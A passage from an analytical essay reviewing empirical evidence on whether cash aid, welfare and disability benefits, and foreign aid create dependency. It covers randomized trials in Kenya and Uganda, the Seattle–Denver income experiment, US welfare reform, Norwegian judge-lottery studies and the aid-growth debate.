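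Crosta and colleagues studied 34 countries and found almost no relation between a country's income and the effects of cash. This may be evidence against the idea that people given cash become more likely to take time off as their country grows richer. But all 34 countries are much poorer than the United States, so the change may happen at higher incomes than the study covered.

The form of payment differs too. Guaranteed income trials in rich countries have mostly paid people monthly for three years or less, the form that did least for business in Kenya. GiveDirectly notes that there are almost no trials of large lump sums or long guaranteed incomes in rich countries, and cautions against assuming that the Kenyan results apply there. But the form of payment can't fully explain the difference in results, because Kenyans on two-year payments did not work less either.

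## What remains after the payments stop

Kenyans on two-year payments worked as much as their neighbors while the money was coming, but they could still have been worse off once it stopped. A farmer might keep working but stop saving for bad years, and then have nothing to fall back on when the payments end. Such harm would show up as recipients falling below the control group, since a return to the control group's level would mean only that the benefit had faded.

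### Three possible paths

Suppose people in two similar groups each earn $100 a month, and one group gets payments for two years. These invented figures show three ways the recipients' earnings could change afterwards.

| | Control group | Lasting gain | Fading | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payments | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Two years after they end | $110 | $140 | $130 | $105 |
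| Ten years after they end | $130 | $160 | $130 | $115 |

In the last column, recipients earn more after ten years than they did before the payments, but $15 a month less than they would have without help. In the fading column, recipients' earnings hold steady while the control group catches up. A gain can also fade because recipients lose it, for instance when they sell a cow to pay a hospital bill.

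Researchers seldom follow people long enough to tell these paths apart. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) counts only about 20 completed decade-long randomized studies of aid programs. People also move. Macours and Maluccio's *Measuring the Long-run Impact of Cash Transfers* describes a survey of Mexicans who were finishing primary school when their families joined a national cash program about 20 years earlier. Only about a third still lived in their home village, and 12 percent had gone to the United States. If the most successful people leave, a survey of those who stayed can make a lasting gain appear to fade.

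Governments often start paying the control group too. In Mexico, the control group waited only 18 months, so comparing the two groups 20 years later measures the effect of starting payments 18 months earlier, which may be much smaller than the effect of the whole program.

### Grants for young Ugandans

In 2008 the Ugandan government offered grants to groups of poor young adults in the country's north, which was recovering from an insurgency. Each group submitted a plan for learning a trade, such as carpentry or tailoring, and buying tools. The government chose 265 of the 535 eligible groups by lottery. The grants averaged $382 per person, about a year's income, and nobody checked how the winners spent the money. The help was close to unconditional, though it went to people who had shown enough initiative to apply.

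Four years later, recipients earned 38 percent more than the control group, according to IPA's *Are Cash Grants (Just) a Jump-Start?*. After nine years, the control group had caught up in income and hours worked. *The (very) long-run impacts of cash grants during a crisis* (Fiala, Rose and colleagues, 2023) added a survey at 12 years, shortly after Uganda's first pandemic lockdown. The table shows the difference in monthly income between recipients and the control group, in 2008 dollars.

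| Years after the grant | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +$8 | +$11 | +$3, within chance |
| 4 | +$11 | +$10 | +$11 |
| 9 | +$2, within chance | +$2, within chance | +$4, within chance |
| 12 | +$7 | +$10 | +$2, within chance |

The gain faded, but if it changed steadily between surveys, it added up to about $720 per person over the first nine years, nearly twice the grant.

None of the surveys found recipients below the control group. The nine-year estimate has a margin of error that runs from a loss of $7 a month to a gain of $12, so it doesn't rule out modest harm. The 12-year estimate nearly rules it out, since its margin extends only to a loss of about $1 a month.

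After 12 years, men who had received a grant were more likely than other men to have work, and they worked longer hours. They had also remained more likely to practice a skilled trade, which may have helped them recover from the lockdown. But Fiala and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the 9-year and 12-year effects, so a small, steady gain would fit the data about as well as one that vanished and came back. *Timing matters* (Fiala, Rose and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, says that these differences between men and women may not be conclusive evidence of the program's long-term effect.

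GiveDirectly reports in its review that the men also had less food insecurity by their own account, but Fiala and colleagues found no effect on food security. For women, the clearest later benefit was to their children. IPA reports that the children of women who had received grants were better at physical skills such as walking.

### Spending in Siaya

GiveDirectly's program in Siaya County, Kenya, gave larger sums and required no plan. It paid $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in a trial of 653 villages. Common Dreams reports that the money came in three installments over eight months, between 2014 and 2017, and covered about 75 percent of a family's expenses.

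GiveDirectly, the charity that ran the program, says early results show recipients spending about 12 percent more than similar households up to seven years later. If $1,000 was three-quarters of a year's spending, 12 percent is about $160 a year, a large return on a single gift. But the researchers have not published these results, and GiveDirectly gives no margin of error. It expects ten-year results by mid-2027.

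### Child deaths in Siaya

*Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) measured the program's effect on children's survival using a village census that recorded more than 100,000 births. The cash reduced deaths before age one by 48 percent and deaths before age five by 45 percent. WBHM's *Researchers discover a secret weapon that saves babies’ lives* reports that the 45 percent reduction is comparable to the effect of vaccines or antimalarial drugs.

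Walker and colleagues think mothers' health and nutrition improved. Hospital births rose by 45 percent, and recipients worked 53 percent less around the time of a birth. That fall in work probably helped keep babies alive, but a researcher who tracked only hours would have counted it as evidence of dependency.

A change in who became pregnant can't explain the result, because deaths fell most in households where the pregnancy had begun before the money arrived. Such a change could have misled the researchers, since births rose briefly by 10 percent and the cash might have led healthier or richer women to have children.

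The protection faded quickly when the cash arrived more than three months from a birth, so babies born years later faced roughly the same risk as if their families had never received the money. Families needed the cash to keep their babies alive and lost the protection when it ran out, which can look like dependency.

In Barrett's terms, the fading benefit would be negative dependency only if the payments had made families less able to protect later babies. Deaths among those babies should then have risen above the level in villages without cash, perhaps because relatives who used to feed a new mother had stopped doing so. Walker and colleagues report that the benefit faded, but they don't report that deaths rose above that level. A simpler explanation is that each pregnancy brings a new need for food, rest and a hospital bed, and a family can't meet it with money it has already spent.

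The gain did last for the babies who were saved. Deaths before age five fell by almost as large a percentage as deaths before age one, which could not have happened if most of the babies saved in their first year had died soon afterwards.

Deaths fell most in households whose spending rose little. Walker and colleagues suggest that families faced a trade-off between investing in health and improving their finances. A survey of income and spending might therefore show almost no gain for a family whose child survived because of the cash.

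### Lower earnings decades later in Seattle and Denver

The strongest evidence of lasting harm comes from the negative income tax experiment in Seattle and Denver, where people also worked less while receiving the payments. *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (Price and Song, 2017) followed the participants for four decades. The payments lasted three or five years and raised the average adult's government benefits by $2,700 a year, in 2013 dollars.

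The surviving records contained no names, so Price and Song identified families by their children's birthdays. Very few families have, for example, children born on May 3, 1961, August 19, 1963, and January 7, 1966. Price and Song searched for such patterns in birth and Social Security records and found 45 percent of the parents in families with at least two children. The share they found was about the same in the payment and control groups.

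The lottery appears to have failed in Seattle, as Riddell and Riddell also found, so the table gives separate estimates for Denver from Price and Song's 2025 online appendix. The figures in parentheses are 95 percent margins of error.

| Effect of the offer on parents | Both cities | Denver only |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings a year, up to age 60 | −$1,761 (±$1,600) | −$1,765 (±$1,970) |
| Share working in a given year | −3.3 points (±2.7) | −2.9 points (±3.6) |
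| Share who ever applied for disability benefits | +6.3 points (±3.9) | +5.6 points (±5.5) |
| Share who ever received them | +2.2 points (±3.7) | +1.0 point (±5.2) |
| Share who had died by 2013 | +1.4 points (±3.8) | +2.8 points (±5.2) |

The drop in earnings is about 7 percent of the average, and the rise in disability applications is about 20 percent. The two groups earned about the same in the first two years after the payments ended, and the gap was largest when participants were between 50 and 60. Most researchers stop after two years, and here they would have found no lasting effect.

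The lost earnings were also large compared with the benefits. Price and Song estimate that for each extra dollar of benefits, an adult earned 64 cents less during the experiment and $2.40 less afterwards, with later earnings discounted by 3 percent a year.

The participants may have saved some of the money and used it to retire early. That would explain the long delay, because people are much closer to retirement at 57 than at 35, and it would mean the lower earnings were partly a benefit. But a dollar of savings can't easily replace $2.40 of lost pay. Price and Song note that Swedish lottery winners gave up only about 11 cents of lifetime earnings for each dollar they won, so extra money alone doesn't normally reduce earnings this much.

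Another possibility is that time out of work led people into worse jobs. *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (Price and Song, 2018), a later version of the paper, suggested that changes of occupation might be responsible. The 2025 appendix contains some support for this. After three years of payments, people ended up in occupations that required slightly less reasoning, mathematics and language and were more often repetitive. Their wages had not clearly fallen in the first two years, but pay may grow more slowly in such jobs. This would be a milder form of the harm Murray feared for Harold.

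The experiment might also have changed how people felt about work or benefits. Soon after the payments began, interviewers asked men six questions about the duty to work. Recipients and controls answered five of them similarly, but recipients were slightly more likely to agree that a household head who turns down full-time work loses his family's respect. Women later answered ten questions about work, and recipients' answers did not clearly differ from controls'. These answers are evidence against a rapid change in attitudes, but the interviews came too early to detect one that took decades.

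### How much weight the Seattle and Denver result can bear

Before the experiment began, Seattle adults in the payment group were earning about $1,400 less a year than those in the control group. That is close to the shortfall Price and Song found decades later. They adjusted for earlier earnings, but people who had just lost good jobs at Boeing may have differed from the control group in other ways. The evidence of worse jobs has the same weakness, because it combines the two cities.

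The estimated fall in earnings is almost identical in Denver, which suggests that Seattle's faulty lottery did not create the whole result. The margin of error is wider in Denver, running from a loss of about $3,700 a year to a gain of $200. For disability applications, the Denver margin just excludes zero. So there is fairly good evidence that the payments reduced earnings later in life, but it comes from one trial in one city.

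Earnings records alone can't show whether the recipients were worse off, because someone who retires comfortably at 57 looks the same in them as someone who can no longer find work. The disability applications suggest that some recipients could no longer find work. More of them applied, but they were not clearly more likely to receive benefits, and those who applied were more likely to be turned down. Price and Song had no data on participants' later savings or on other benefits such as food stamps, so they could not calculate total income.

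The poorest families do not seem to have lost earnings. Adults from families with incomes below about $14,000 before the experiment later earned $942 a year more than similar controls, though the margin of error is over $3,000. Adults from families in the middle group, with incomes up to $32,000, earned about $2,900 less. Single women lost the most, about $4,900 a year. With so many subgroups, some of these differences could be due to chance.

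The control families also had access to welfare, food stamps and unemployment insurance. The experiment compared generous help with less generous help, so it can't show how either group would have fared without any.

Families also lost 50 to 80 cents of their payment for each dollar they earned. If the later losses came from time out of work, a flat payment that reduces work less should do less lasting harm. Families whose payments shrank faster did not have larger later losses, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the rate mattered. A long-lasting flat payment might therefore cause similar harm.

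How long the payments last may matter more. Parents offered five years of payments were 7.9 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits than those offered three, though their earnings were similar. If that difference is real, a permanent program could have a larger effect than the experiment did.

Price and Song found no clear effect on the participants' 5,658 children. As adults, the children of families offered payments earned $356 a year less than the control group's children, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they could rule out a reduction of more than about $1,500. Those children were also no more likely to apply for disability benefits. But children whose parents were offered five years of payments instead of three were 3.4 percentage points less likely to work in a given year and 3.5 points more likely to receive disability benefits. Price and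 Song consider this evidence only suggestive because they tested many subgroups.

### Young people who lost disability benefits at 18

Withholding help can also mean taking it away from people who already have it. If help keeps people passive, removing it should push them to support themselves. A 1996 change in American law made it possible to test this.

SSI covers disabled children in poor families as well as adults. Before the reform, most of these children moved to adult benefits at 18 without a new medical review. The reform required a review for those who turned 18 after August 22, 1996. Someone born on August 21, 1978, was therefore likely to keep the benefit, while someone born two days later had to requalify under the adult rules. A two-day age difference should not otherwise affect how someone's life turns out. NBER's *The Impacts of Disability Benefits on Employment and Crime*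 reports that about 36 percent of those reviewed lost their benefits, which were worth nearly $10,000 a year.

*Does Welfare Prevent Crime?* (Deshpande and Mueller-Smith, 2022) compared young people on either side of the cutoff using benefit, earnings and court records. In response to losing SSI, about twice as many were charged with crimes that bring in money as held a steady job paying $15,000 a year. Losing SSI raised the total number of criminal charges by 20 percent over the next two decades and the chance of being in prison or jail in a given year by 60 percent.

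According to LSE (2022), violent crime hardly rose, which suggests many of these young people were trying to replace the lost income. The extra cost of police, courts and prisons nearly equaled what taxpayers saved on benefits.

The effect on crime lasted even though the difference in benefits between the two groups shrank. One likely reason is that a criminal record makes it harder to get a job. A young man who sells stolen goods at 19 because he has no other income may still be failing background checks at 35. Cutting off help can cause lasting harm, and a helper who withholds help to build independence has to take that into account.

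Defenders of withholding help could reply that years of SSI had already weakened these young people. A family could lose the benefit if the child's condition improved, so parents may have had less reason to prepare the child for work. The study can't rule this out, because everyone in it had received SSI as a child. It measured the effect of removing help, which could differ from the effect of never giving it.

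So these young people may have needed the help all along, as the diabetic needed insulin, or the help may have made them dependent, as steroids did the other patient. A doctor takes a patient off steroids by lowering the dose gradually, and checks that the patient's adrenal glands have recovered before stopping the drug.

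## Long stays on welfare and their effect on children

Murray described welfare dependency as a state of mind, which takes time to form. In *The Dynamics of Dependence* (1983), the American researchers Mary Jo Bane and David Ellwood measured how long people stayed on AFDC, the cash program that Murray attacked. They found that most people who started on it left within a few years, but that most people receiving it at any given time were in the middle of a long stay.

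### Short stays and long stays

Suppose ten families go on welfare each year, and nine of them stay for one year while one stays for eleven. Once the program has run for eleven years, the rolls include nine short-stay families, all from the latest year, and eleven long-stay families, one from each year. Only 10 percent of the families who start on welfare stay long, but 11 of the 20 on the rolls, or 55 percent, are long-stayers. If all families get the same yearly payment, the long-stayers also get 55 percent of the money.

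If an official asked these 20 families how long they had been on welfare so far, ten would say less than a year, including one long-stayer who had only just arrived. ASPE, the research office of the US health department, published real figures on families' time on welfare so far. About half of the families on AFDC had been on it for two years or less, but the figures don't show how much longer each family would stay.

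Many families also left welfare and came back. *Time on Welfare* reports that the median stay was two years but the median total time was four, because 40 percent of those who left after a first stay later returned. Nearly 31 percent of recipients were on welfare in at least eight of 15 years. According to the National Academies, Bane and Ellwood divided recipients into long-termers, short-termers and "cyclers", who go on and off welfare. A cycler who takes three jobs in ten years and loses them all may spend as long on welfare as a mother who never looks for work, so total time is a poor measure of initiative.

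Long stays on welfare don't by themselves show that welfare changed anyone. In *Slipping into and out of Poverty* (1986), Bane and Ellwood found the same pattern in poverty itself, with most people who are poor at any given time in the middle of a long spell. If a mother is poor for ten years, her poverty is enough to explain why she stays on welfare that long.

The longer people have been on welfare, the smaller the share who leave each year. This would happen if welfare were a trap, but it can also happen when each person's chance of leaving stays the same. Suppose 100 mothers with good job prospects each have a 50 percent chance of leaving in any year, and 100 mothers in poor health each have a 10 percent chance. In the first year 60 of the 200 leave, or 30 percent. The 140 who remain include 90 of the mothers in poor health, so only 34 leave in the second year, or 24 percent. In the third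 year about 19 percent leave.

*Duration of Public Assistance Receipt* adjusted for measured and unmeasured differences between recipients and still found that the longer they stayed on welfare, the less likely they were to leave for good. This is some evidence of a trap, but researchers can adjust for unmeasured differences only by making assumptions about them. Employers might also create the trap by rejecting an applicant with a five-year gap in her work record, no matter how much she wants the job.

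### The 1996 reform

In 1996 Congress replaced AFDC with TANF, largely to end long stays. Most adults now had to work to receive benefits, and federal money could support an adult for no more than five years in a lifetime. States had been testing similar rules since 1992. *Welfare Reform and the Intergenerational Transmission of Dependence* (Hartley, Lamarche and Ziliak, 2019) reports that by 2012 the number of recipients had fallen by 67 percent, to about what it had been fifty years earlier.

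The reform was only one reason many single mothers went to work in the late 1990s. The economy was booming, and the government had greatly expanded the Earned Income Tax Credit, which adds to the pay of low-wage parents and gives nothing to those without earnings. Hartley and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the economy did more than the new rules to reduce the number of people on welfare, both before and after 1996, although the rules mattered more in the later period.

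The welfare rolls shrank more because fewer families joined than because more left. Some of the families that didn't join had found work, but states also turned applicants away. Thirty-two states offered some applicants a single payment, typically worth three months of benefits, instead of enrolling them. A family that takes this payment is left out of the official count of recipients, whether or not anyone in it finds a job.

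Randomized trials can separate the effect of the new rules from that of the boom, because the treatment and control groups live through the same economy. The National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies tested 11 programs in the 1990s that required parents on welfare to look for work or take classes. Most of the programs raised employment and earnings, which means many of these mothers could work more than they had been. But their incomes hardly changed, because they lost about as much in benefits as they gained in pay.

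Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project paid single parents a generous temporary supplement if they left welfare for full-time work, and it raised both employment and income. The effects on their children were mixed, according to a research review in *Welfare Reform* (Simonsen, Skipper and Smith, 2026). Those aged three to eight at the start did somewhat better in mathematics. Those aged nine to 15 reported more minor delinquency, smoking, drinking and drug use, though many of the older children did not answer the survey.

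Some critics of welfare were disappointed by the reform too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that it had cut the rolls without making former recipients self-sufficient. Cato partly blamed weak enforcement, and wanted private charity to replace government assistance altogether.

### Lenient and strict judges in Norway

In Norway, adults are more than twice as likely to receive disability insurance if a parent has received it. This could be partly because health problems such as bad backs run in families, and because parents and children often live in the same town with few jobs. *Family Welfare Cultures* (Dahl, Kostol and Mogstad, 2014) separates the effect of a parent's benefit from these shared causes.

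When Norwegian officials reject a disability claim, the applicant can appeal to a court in Oslo. The court assigns cases to judges in rotation, without regard to their content, and the judge never meets the applicant. A judge at the 10th percentile of leniency allows about 9 percent of appeals, while one at the 90th allows about 22 percent. Two parents with equally bad backs may therefore get different decisions only because their files arrived on different days.

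Five years later, about 2.5 percent of the adult children whose parents had a strict judge were on disability insurance, compared with about 3 percent of those whose parents had a lenient one. This half-point difference understates the effect on the children whose parents' outcome depended on the judge, because most parents would have got the same answer from either judge. Only about 13 in 100 got the benefit because their judge was lenient. If their children account for the whole difference, the effect on those children is 0.5 ÷ 0.13, or about 4 percentage points. Dahl and his co-authors used all 79 judges and unrounded figures, and estimated an effect of 6 points after five years and 12 points after ten. They calculate that only about 1 percent of these children would have been on the benefit if the judge had turned their parents down.

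The children were at least 18 when the judge ruled, so their upbringing can't explain the result. Knowing how to apply can't explain it either, because parents who lost their appeals had been through the same process. Dahl and colleagues think the children learned from their parents' experience whether a claim was worth making. In a summary for Microeconomic Insights, they add that children whose parents had a lenient judge were more likely to report the same type of disorder as the parent.

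The children did not become more likely to claim ordinary cash welfare, though we would expect them to if they had simply become more willing to live on public money. Some may have been disabled and learned how to get help they were entitled to. But the children also became less likely to work or go into higher education, so the effect probably harmed some of them.

### Why the average effect is smaller

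The judge lottery provides evidence about only a small share of families on disability insurance. Out of 1,000 claims, officials approve about 750 at the first step. About 62 of the 250 rejected applicants appeal. A strict judge would allow about 6 of those appeals and a lenient one about 14. The choice of judge therefore decides the outcome for about eight families, and the 12-point estimate applies only to their children.

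These parents are marginal cases, often with conditions that are hard to verify, such as back pain or mental illness. About 65 percent of them had little schooling, compared with 53 percent of all parents on the benefit. A father paralyzed by a stroke would get the benefit without an appeal, so the estimate doesn't include his children.

De Haan and Schreiner (2018), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Welfare Dependency*, asked how large the effect could be for the children of all recipients. They followed 258,452 Norwegians born between 1980 and 1984. By age 30, about 6.3 percent of those who had a parent on disability insurance when they were teenagers had received it themselves, compared with 2.3 percent of the others, a gap of 4.0 percentage points.

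The true effect is 6.3 percent minus the share of the same children who would have claimed if their parents had not. Nobody can observe that share, but De Haan and Schreiner could set a lower limit on it. Parents on the benefit had less schooling and much lower earnings than other parents, so the researchers assumed that, even if these parents had not claimed, their children would have claimed at least as often as other children, 2.3 percent of whom did. Under that assumption, the effect is at most 4.0 percentage points.

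They narrowed the range by also assuming that children from places with more unemployment, or with less educated parents, would on average claim at least as often as other children in the same position. For example, if the data show that at least 4 percent of children from towns with moderate unemployment would have claimed anyway, the same must be true in towns with high unemployment, even if the data from those towns alone would allow 3 percent. With these assumptions, at least 3.6 percent of the recipients' children would have claimed anyway, so the average effect is at most 2.7 points. Dahl and colleagues estimated that a parent's award raised applications by 9.5 points among the most comparable children, those who were under 18 when the judge ruled.

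De Haan and Schreiner did the same for cash assistance, which Norway pays to people who have no other way to support themselves.

| Effect of parents' receipt on the share of children who later claim | Disability insurance | Cash assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 4.0 points | 22.3 points |
| Largest possible average effect | 2.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Smallest, if parents' receipt never reduces claiming on average | 1.2 points | 4.2 points |

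The upper limit for cash assistance allows for a large effect. The figures in the bottom row are weaker evidence because they rest on the assumption that money does not help children become self-supporting. The published version of the study, *The Intergenerational Transmission of Welfare Dependency* (2025), also concludes that much of the correlation comes from selection and that the average effect is well below the estimates for marginal cases.

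The average effect can be small even if the effect on a few marginal families is large. Slightly stricter rules mainly affect marginal families, so the judge lottery is the better guide to what would happen to their children. To decide whether to abolish the benefit, a government would need to know the average effect.

### What happened when governments cut parents' benefits

The Netherlands tightened its disability rules in 1993 but exempted recipients aged 45 or over. In an article for VoxEU, Dahl and Gielen compare the children of parents just below that age with those of parents just above it. The stricter rules made the younger parents 5.5 percentage points more likely to have left the program by 1999. By 2014, when the children were about 37, those with younger parents were 1.1 percentage points less likely to have claimed disability insurance themselves, where the average was 10 percent.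 They had also earned about €7,200 more in total, just under 2 percent, and spent slightly longer in education.

This is good evidence for withholding help, because the cut seems to have helped the next generation support itself. But the Dutch parents' earnings rose enough to replace much of what they lost, so their total income changed little at first, although it fell later.

In 2016 Denmark capped welfare benefits and added a work requirement. Simonsen and colleagues compared mothers on welfare when the reform passed with those on welfare a year earlier. Government payments to the mothers fell by about 12 percent. The mothers worked only about four more hours a month, and their households had over €300 less a month after taxes and rent. The children's school results did not get worse in the first year, but reports to child protection services rose substantially. These reports were typically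 about children's behavior, poor care or conflict at home.

An earlier Danish reform cut benefits for newly arrived refugees by about half. In studies that Simonsen and colleagues review, refugees' children then did worse on language tests and got less education, and more teenagers committed crimes. Many refugees had been through war, so other families might cope better with such a cut.

A likely reason for the difference is that the Dutch parents found work and most of the Danish parents did not. The two countries changed different benefits more than twenty years apart, so other explanations are possible. But someone who withholds help for the sake of a family's children needs to know whether the parents can earn the money instead.

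### Mothers and daughters in the United States

Hartley and colleagues studied American mothers and daughters surveyed between 1968 and 2013. To separate the effect of welfare from the effects of the mothers' own characteristics, they used the maximum benefit in each state when the daughter was aged 12 to 18, since more mothers sign up where benefits are higher. They estimated that a mother's time on welfare raised her daughter's chance of receiving it as an adult by about 25 percentage points.

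The reforms of the 1990s reduced that effect by at least half. Some reduction was inevitable, because far fewer women of any background were on welfare afterwards. Allowing for this, Hartley and colleagues still find a reduction of at least 30 percent. But when they counted food stamps and disability payments as well as cash welfare, the link between mothers' and daughters' use of benefits was as strong as before. The link between a mother's welfare use and her daughter's education and income did not weaken either. The reforms may have broken a habit of using cash welfare, but they did not make the daughters any better off.

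The 25-point estimate is valid only if a state's benefit level affects daughters solely through their mothers' use of welfare, but states that pay more may also differ in their schools or job markets. *The Intergenerational Transmission Of Welfare Receipt* (Pepper, 2000), an American study that used a method like De Haan and Schreiner's, also points toward a real effect. But it had data on only 310 people, and its closest comparable estimate ranges from 8 to 57 points.

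A German study, *Intergenerational Transmission of Welfare Benefit Receipt* (Feichtmayer and Riphahn, 2023), found that children from welfare families claimed welfare much more often as adults than other children did, but it found no evidence that their parents' welfare had caused this. The study compared siblings whose parents had been on welfare during different parts of their childhoods. Siblings share most of their family background, so if welfare itself were the cause, the child who lived with it longer should claim more as an adult. This comparison can miss an effect that reaches the whole family, for example if an older brother passes on what he saw at home to a sister who was too young to notice.

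Feichtmayer and Riphahn also found mixed results when they reviewed studies from other countries. Studies of cash welfare in Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia found no causal effect, but a study in Quebec and several in the United States found one.

### Benefits that people lose by working

Every benefit in these studies of transmission shrinks or stops when people earn enough. Disability insurance discourages work especially strongly. Norway pays it only to people who have lost at least half their capacity to work, and it replaces about two-thirds of their lost earnings. Taking a full-time job weakens an applicant's claim, so she has a reason to avoid work while officials consider it, which can take years if she has to appeal or reapply.

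This is a substitution effect on top of the income effect, and children can also learn from it which health complaints officials accept and whether an appeal is worth the trouble. A family that receives $1,000 a month unconditionally doesn't have to win a claim or defend a diagnosis, and its members can take jobs without losing the money. If children mainly inherit beliefs about how to get a benefit, as the Norwegian evidence suggests, they have little to learn from a payment like this.

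Parents who work less because of unconditional cash might still teach their children to care less about work. To test this, researchers have to study children whose families received money whether or not the parents worked.

### Money that reached parents

The Eastern Cherokee casino payments began in 1996 and gave each adult about $4,000 a year, whether or not they worked. Akee and colleagues compared the members' children with other children in the area. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year raised education by about a year at age 21 and reduced minor crime at 16 and 17 by 22 percent. These children had more reason than most to expect unearned money all their lives, yet they stayed in school longer. Some of the improvement may have come from the jobs and public money that the casino also brought to the small community.

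American states paid "mothers' pensions" to poor mothers, most of them widows, from 1911 until AFDC's predecessor replaced the pensions in the 1930s. Anna Aizer and colleagues (2016) traced the sons of women who had applied. Sons of accepted mothers lived about a year longer than sons of rejected mothers, got about a third of a year more schooling and had higher incomes as adults. Officials often rejected mothers who had other means of support, which would make the pensions' effect look smaller than it was. They also rejected some mothers they considered unfit, which would make the effect look larger. The pensions were not fully unconditional, but the results show no sign that sons became passive because their mothers had lived on public money.

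In a review that cites the pension study and later papers by Akee, Simonsen and colleagues write that studies of lasting increases in family income consistently find better emotional health and more education among children. But most of these studies did not assign the extra income at random, and the results of a recent randomized trial have been disappointing.

### Baby's First Years

In 2018 and 2019, researchers visited maternity wards in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and Minneapolis–St. Paul and recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line. They chose 400 by lottery to receive $333 a month and gave the other 600 $20 a month, a difference of about $3,750 a year. The payments had no conditions. The researchers promised them for 40 months and later extended them to 76.

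*Effects of a monthly unconditional cash transfer starting at birth* (Gennetian, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) found that mothers who got the larger payment spent more money on their children during the first three years, and more time on activities such as reading to them. This counts against the fear that free money makes parents neglectful. The extra money and time also seemed likely to help the children develop, and an early test had found hints of a change in brain activity at age one.

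By age four, the children were doing no better. Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development*, found no significant difference in language, self-control, emotional and behavioral problems, brain activity, spatial reasoning, early reading skills or diagnoses of developmental conditions. Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health*, found no clear improvement in health either.

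Noble and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, or 3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15, so they could easily have missed a one-point gain. They also report that the payments did not reduce mothers' stress or the family's material hardship, and reducing these is one of the main ways money might help children. The New Republic's *Cash Payments Were Never Meant to Be a Cure-All for Poor Americans* argues that the pandemic makes the results hard to interpret. Government relief payments raised incomes in both groups, so the trial's larger payment may have mattered less.

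The trial seriously weakens the claim that a few hundred dollars a month will noticeably improve a small child's development, but it doesn't support the claim that the money does harm. The Cherokee study measured outcomes in the late teens and early twenties, and the mothers' pension study measured them over whole lifetimes, so similar benefits could still appear. Baby's First Years' *Statistical Analysis Plans for Phase 1 and Phase 2* (2026) cover further tests at ages six and eight. The oldest children will turn 18 in 2036, and only after that can researchers find out whether the payments changed how many of them claim welfare.

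## Whether foreign aid makes governments dependent

Moyo argued that aid weakens governments partly by replacing taxes. Suppose a government spends $100 a year per citizen, all of it from taxes, and donors offer another $40. It can spend $140, or it can cut taxes to $60 and still spend $100. If it cuts taxes, farmers need not work less, and some may farm more because they keep more of what they earn. But the government now gets 40 percent of its budget from abroad, and citizens who pay less tax may take less interest in how it spends the money.

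Moss (2009), in *Dambisa Moyo's (Serious) Challenge to the Development Business*, thought this part of Moyo's argument applied to many African governments. He had earlier described a possible "aid-institutions paradox", in which donors weaken the institutions they want to build.

Researchers have looked for the effect directly, in taxes and the quality of government, and indirectly, in economic growth. If aid badly damaged governments, countries that received more of it should have grown more slowly than they otherwise would have.

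### Why aid and growth are hard to separate

Rajan and Subramanian (2005), in *Aid and Growth*, found that countries that received more aid between 1960 and 2000 grew more slowly. Each extra percentage point of national income received in aid was associated with annual growth about 0.1 percentage points lower. They warned against reading this as an effect of aid, because donors often give more to countries in trouble.

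Suppose a drought would cut a country's growth from 3 percent to −2 percent, and emergency aid limits the damage so that growth is zero. The records will show a year of high aid and no growth, although the aid helped. But if donors reward governments that are already doing well, aid will seem to cause growth that would have happened without it.

As Tarp notes in *Aid effectiveness*, nobody can observe the same country both with and without aid, so every estimate of aid's effect depends on debatable assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

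### Aid under good policies

The most influential estimate came from two World Bank economists. Burnside and Dollar (2000), in *Aid, policies, and growth*, asked whether aid works better where economic policy is good. They used data on more than 50 developing countries in six four-year periods from 1970 to 1993, and scored each government's policies on its budget balance, inflation and openness to trade. Their basic equation was:

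growth = b<sub>1</sub> × aid + b<sub>2</sub> × aid × policy + other factors

One more percentage point of aid therefore changes growth by b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub> × policy. After dropping five extreme observations, they estimated b<sub>1</sub> at −0.02 and b<sub>2</sub> at 0.19. By these estimates, an extra point of aid had almost no effect on growth in a country with a policy score of 0, but raised it by −0.02 + 0.19 × 3, or 0.55 points a year, in a country with a score of 3.

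Easterly reports in *Can Foreign Aid Buy Growth?* that the World Bank, the British and Canadian aid agencies, and newspapers cited this result. President George W. Bush used much the same reasoning in March 2002, when he announced a $5 billion increase in American aid for countries with sound policies.

In *New Data, New Doubts*, Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2003) used the same method but rebuilt the data from the original sources, filling gaps and adding four years. The table shows b<sub>2</sub> as the sample grows.

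| Data | Observations | b<sub>2</sub> | Effect of one more point of aid at a policy score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 270 | 0.19 | +0.55 points |
| Rebuilt, original countries and years | 268 | 0.34 | +0.77 points |
| Rebuilt, more countries, original years | 291 | −0.08, within chance | −0.12 points |
| Rebuilt, more countries, up to 1997 | 345 | −0.15, within chance | −0.27 points |

Adding a net 23 observations was enough to reverse the sign. In a reply, also called *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, Burnside and Dollar (2004) traced the change to eight added countries, especially Jordan, Papua New Guinea and Uganda. Jordan and Papua New Guinea had grown poorly despite good policies and plenty of aid, while Uganda had grown well with poor policies. They still believed that policy mattered. In the new data, countries with both good policies and high aid grew fastest, but only 0.66 points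 faster than those with good policies and less aid, a difference that chance could explain.

The finding also depended on definitions. When counting cheap loans as aid, Burnside and Dollar had included only the gift element. When Easterly used the standard measure of aid, which is very closely correlated with theirs, the result disappeared from the original data too. It also disappeared over periods of 12 or 24 years, although aid should have more chance to work when good policies last.

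Easterly and his co-authors' result removes one reason for thinking that aid works in well-governed countries. They did not conclude that aid fails, and their result gives no evidence that it does harm.

### Aid that follows old ties

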